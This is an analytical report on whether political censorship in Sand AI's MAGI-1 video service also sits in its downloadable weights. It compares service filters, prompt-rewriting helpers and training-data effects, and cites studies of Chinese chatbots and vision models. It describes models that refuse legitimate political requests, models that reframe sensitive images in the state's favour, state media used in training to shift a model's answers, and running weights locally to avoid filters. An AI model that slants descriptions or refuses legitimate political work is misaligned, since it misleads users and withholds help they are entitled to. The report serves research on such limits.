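The most likely explanation combines all three. Chinese rules explain why a Beijing company would build a filter for political images, while caution and convenience explain why it would apply the filter to everyone. The case for a strict legal duty towards foreign users is weaker because it depends on the broad reading of the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Comparing accounts inside and outside mainland China would help to separate the explanations. If the service blocked political images only for mainland accounts, legal duty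 would be the best explanation. If it blocked them for both groups, the result would favour caution or a shared system, though it would not rule out the broad reading of the law.

### Sexual images of real people

Chinese rules also prohibit obscene content, so a company that followed them closely would guard against sexual videos as well as political ones. But in *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn*, 404 Media reported that a number of generators, mostly from Chinese companies, lacked the most basic safeguards against nonconsensual nudity and pornography. People were already using them widely to make such content, often with a single photograph of the victim and a short text prompt. 404 Media's illustrated example came from Pixverse, a different company's service, so it doesn't show how well Sand AI's filter handled such requests.

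Part of the difference may be technical. A service can recognise a famous photograph of Tiananmen as soon as someone uploads it, whereas an ordinary portrait becomes a problem only when the user asks for something sexual. But a service can also check prompts for such requests. Hany Farid, an expert on synthetic media at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E checked both prompts and finished images fairly well, and that filtering output was already relatively standard. Chinese companies could have used similar methods.

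The law is stricter on this point than these services' practice suggests. Article 14 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to notify the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. Chinese authorities have also prosecuted AI pornography, as in the Alien Chat case. The text of the rules alone therefore can't explain the uneven protection. Companies probably expected officials to respond faster and more seriously to a political video than to a sexual video of a private person, particularly one living abroad, and invested in their filters accordingly.

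## Do the downloadable weights carry the same limits?

The refusals on Sand AI's service probably don't carry over to the downloadable weights. The service likely rejected pictures of Tiananmen with an input filter, which would be separate software on the company's servers and not part of MAGI-1's weights. The weights could still have other limits, such as difficulty drawing a subject that was missing from the training data. No public test seems to have compared the service with the weights, so the answer has to be inferred from how MAGI-1 works and from what researchers have found in other Chinese models.

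### Where a limit can sit

A company can restrict a video generator in four places. Two of these are filters on its service, one that checks the input before it reaches the model and one that checks the output afterward. The downloadable weights don't include these filters, although another host may add its own.

Some services also use a helper model to rewrite the user's prompt before the video model receives it. The helper has its own weights, so any bias in it affects local users only if they run the same helper.

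Developers can also train a finished model further so that it refuses or avoids certain subjects. This changes the weights, so the effect remains in every downloaded copy. The choice of training data shapes the weights too. A model trained without images or video of a particular person can't draw that person accurately from a name, whoever runs it.

*MAGI-1* describes three stages of training at rising resolution, followed by distillation, and no stage that teaches the model to refuse. MAGI-1 can't refuse in words, so Sand AI would have had to train it to produce video that is blank, blurred or off the subject. Any limit outside the service is more likely to come from the training data or the helper model.

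### What the training data may lack

Sand AI started with tens of petabytes of video and images. Its filters removed clips with poor picture quality, bad exposure, shaky cameras, or too much or too little motion. Other filters detected logos, subtitles, large amounts of text and narrators' faces in the corner of the screen, and a further step removed duplicates. *MAGI-1* lists no filters for political content.

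There may still have been a political filter. After these steps, a multimodal language model, which reads pictures as well as text, checked the remaining clips for "more complex bad cases", but Sand AI did not publish the criteria. The company says only that its material came from a wide range of sources. If many were Chinese platforms, censors may have removed political footage before Sand AI collected its material. The list also has no filter for pornography, which developers commonly exclude, so it may cover only the checks for technical quality.

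A draft Chinese national standard would require developers to check all training data, including images and video, for illegal or harmful material before using it, according to *The party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian think tank ASPI.

The quality filters could have removed political footage by accident, because news broadcasts have logos and captions, protesters carry banners with text on them, and witnesses film shaky video. This is an inference from the list of filters, and Sand AI has not said how much such footage they removed.

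A gap in the training data should limit text-to-video more than image-to-video, though this too is an inference, based on how MAGI-1 starts from a picture. Suppose a user wants a video of the "Tank Man", who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989. Given only text, the model has to generate the avenue, the tanks and the man from what it learned in training. If the user uploads the photograph, the first frame already contains all of these, and the model only has to make the people and vehicles move, which it can learn to do from other footage.

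The gap in training data might still show later in the clip, for example if a leader photographed in profile turned to face the camera and the model had to invent the rest of the face. But TechCrunch's finding concerned uploaded images, where missing training data should matter least.

### The model that rewrites prompts

Sand AI trained MAGI-1 on long, detailed captions, but users often type only a few words, so the company used a multimodal language model to expand their prompts. For image-to-video, one part of the process describes the uploaded picture and another predicts what will happen next. The large model Sand AI first used for this was slow and expensive, so the company trained a smaller one, with about 7 billion parameters, on roughly 2 million examples to imitate it.

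A biased helper could change a video without refusing the request. If it described the Tank Man photograph as a military parade, it might also predict that the tanks would keep rolling. The video model would then receive the original photograph with misleading instructions.

Models of about this size do make such errors. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models that read images, seven of them Chinese. When asked to describe a picture, the models refused in 0.9% of trials and gave descriptions favouring the Chinese government's account in 8.8%. One described tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade". On images with a history of censorship, the rate of favourable descriptions was 18.4% for the Chinese models and 5.9% for the other two.

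The size of that gap is uncertain. Another AI model that scored the same answers found a much smaller difference between Chinese and other models overall, and human experts often disagreed about what counted as favouring the government. The trend is clearer within Alibaba's Qwen family, where slanted answers rose from 4.8% to 33% across all the tests over four generations, while refusals fell from 9% to 4.6%. Counting only refusals would therefore have made the newer models look less restricted.

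Sand AI has not named the large model that its helper imitated, so these results show only that the risk is real. *MAGI-2 Preview* supplies instructions for a language model that users choose as their helper, and the video model it describes also accepts unexpanded prompts. That video model uses a Qwen model to turn the prompt into numbers, but the Qwen model writes no description, so the findings about slanted answers may not apply to it.

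### What Chinese chatbot services block

The clearest evidence of filters outside the model comes from chatbots. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested five services in March 2025, the month before MAGI-1 came out. They published the results in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They asked 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times each, and recorded the traffic between the service and the browser, which let them see at which stage a block occurred.

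| Service | Questions blocked at least once (of 240) | Blocks at input | Blocks around web search | Blocks at output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 0.2% | 21.2% | 78.6% |
| Kimi | 117 | 15.6% | 31.5% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 37.8% (input and search together) | | 62.2% |
| Qwen | 62 | 74% | None | 26% |
| Doubao | 14 | 88.7% | None | 11.3% |

The total of 240 counts each language version of a question separately, and the percentages are shares of each service's blocks, including repeats. Input filters were very consistent. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao all blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both forms of Chinese before their models could answer. Output filters were much less predictable. Of the 349 questions that triggered one, only 29 did so in all five attempts.

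Output blocks also show what the model would have answered without the service's filter. When the researchers asked who leads China, Qwen sent the browser an answer naming Xi Jinping, which the service then replaced with a content warning. Ablove and colleagues note that open-source equivalents of these hosted models lack such filters.

Ablove and colleagues also encountered the filters outside China, in the United States, which makes it more plausible that Sand AI, too, used one filter for everyone.

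### The same models on other hosts

Downloadable weights can have limits of their own, apart from the service's filters. *R1dacted* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 model, when run locally, still refused some questions about Chinese politics or gave stock answers praising China. DeepSeek's service added another layer of limits. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some requests to R1 through DeepSeek's own programming interface produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

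These limits can also pass from one model to another. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found R1's censorship in smaller models trained on its output. Sand AI made its helper in a similar way, so the helper could have inherited limits from the larger model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) examined R1 and Qwen3 and identified a feature in each model, or recurring pattern of internal activity, linked to Chinese government positions.

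Tests with images support the same conclusion. ASPI asked Chinese models to describe sensitive pictures and got more refusals through hosting companies based in Singapore than through American ones. The American hosts still returned some refusals, which ASPI takes as evidence that the models themselves contain limits. That is the most likely explanation, although a host can also add filters without announcing them.

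The balance between the two layers varies by company. An older test, ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, found that Qianwen and Baichuan answered differently on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, than on platforms for users in China. DeepSeek followed the party line on both.

More recently, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts about 50 factual claims critical of China, with four versions of each request. Kimi K3 complied with 24% of these requests, compared with 88% for harmless political claims. Its provider, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 requests before the model could answer. Kimi complied with about a third of the rest, so the filter explains only part of the gap.

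DeepSeek V4 Flash fell even further, from 96% to 18%, but GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, fell only from 99% to 92%. A model's Chinese origin is therefore a poor guide to how restricted it is, and Sand AI's models need to be tested separately.

Regulation probably explains some of the limits inside the models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 political questions. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others less than 3%. ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models, and the version tested predated the Interim Measures. Its academic origins could also explain its low rate, and Pan and Xu caution that their study can't establish the cause.

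### State media in training data

A government can influence models outside its legal reach through their training data. A 2026 study in *Nature* tested this by further training Llama 2, an American open-weight model, on news scripted by the Chinese state. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that after 6,400 examples, the model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, while the original called the country an autocracy.

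The researchers couldn't retrain commercial American models, so they compared the models' answers in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o. The models could also reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, which suggests they had seen it in training. The Llama experiment is stronger evidence of causation, because language could affect an answer in other ways.

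Some of this should apply to video. Filters run outside the model, so they can work with any kind of output, and a video model also depends on what its training data contain. MAGI-1's helper is a language model, so the findings about slanted descriptions are directly relevant. Refusal rates don't transfer as easily. A chatbot has to know about an event to answer a question about it, and developers can train it to refuse. MAGI-1 can animate a photograph of an event without knowing what happened there, so R1's refusals are poor evidence that MAGI-1 would fail on a picture of Tiananmen.

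### Publishing weights and offering a service

The Interim Measures cover only services for the mainland public, so companies that only do research and development, or use a model internally, fall outside them, according to the lawyers 解, 任 and 周. This suggests that publishing weights is not in itself a regulated service. Article 17 ties the security assessment to services for the public, although Pan and Xu, who cite it, describe the Measures as requiring approval of every Chinese language model before release.

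On the narrower reading, a third party that hosts MAGI-1 for users in mainland China becomes the provider and is responsible for screening, filing and any illegal videos. A host that serves only people abroad would fall outside the Interim Measures and be subject to its own country's laws. This is also an inference.

Sand AI might still have duties if the host operated in China. The Deep Synthesis Provisions apply to "technical supporters" as well as service providers, and 解, 任 and 周 say that both must file if the service can influence public opinion. It is unclear whether a company becomes a technical supporter just by publishing weights that a stranger later uses.

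The law can also affect foreign users indirectly. A company that wants to offer a public service in China has good reason to train a model that will pass the official review. If it then publishes the same model, foreign users who download it also get any limits from that training.

### Who can use the weights

Open weights let people run a model without the developer's filters, but a hobbyist with one gaming card can run only the small version of MAGI-1. Another company could host the larger open models for paying customers, but the Hugging Face page for *MAGI-2 Preview* lists no such provider. So most people who want Sand AI's newer models have to use a hosted service and accept its filters.

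### A test that would settle the matter

Researchers could compare the limits by running the same pictures through Sand AI's service, a third-party host and a local copy of the weights. Each sensitive picture would need a neutral match, such as a crowd in another city's square for Tiananmen, or another head of state in a similar pose for Xi Jinping. All three systems would need to run the same model version with the same settings and expanded prompt, which rules out the finished MAGI-2 until Sand AI publishes its weights.

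The researchers should count refusals and degraded clips separately. A refusal is easy to recognise, but viewers would have to check the clips for frozen motion, distorted faces or action that ignores the prompt, without knowing which system made them. The researchers would need to try each picture several times, because the random starting noise changes the result and output filters can be inconsistent.

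If only Sand AI's service refused the sensitive pictures, and the local copy animated them as well as their neutral matches, the limit would be in the service. If the sensitive clips were worse than the neutral ones on all three systems, the weights would be the likely cause. Repeating the test with Sand AI's prompt-rewriting helper switched on would show whether rewriting affects the results, and text-only requests would help to expose gaps in the training data.

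Detecting a small difference in quality would require many pictures. If 20% of neutral clips and 30% of sensitive ones were poor, testing 100 pictures of each kind would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, too wide to confirm the 10-point difference. With 300 of each, the margin would be about 7 points. A non-Chinese video model should go through the same test, because American models can also avoid these subjects. Osmonbekov describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board in which Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi.
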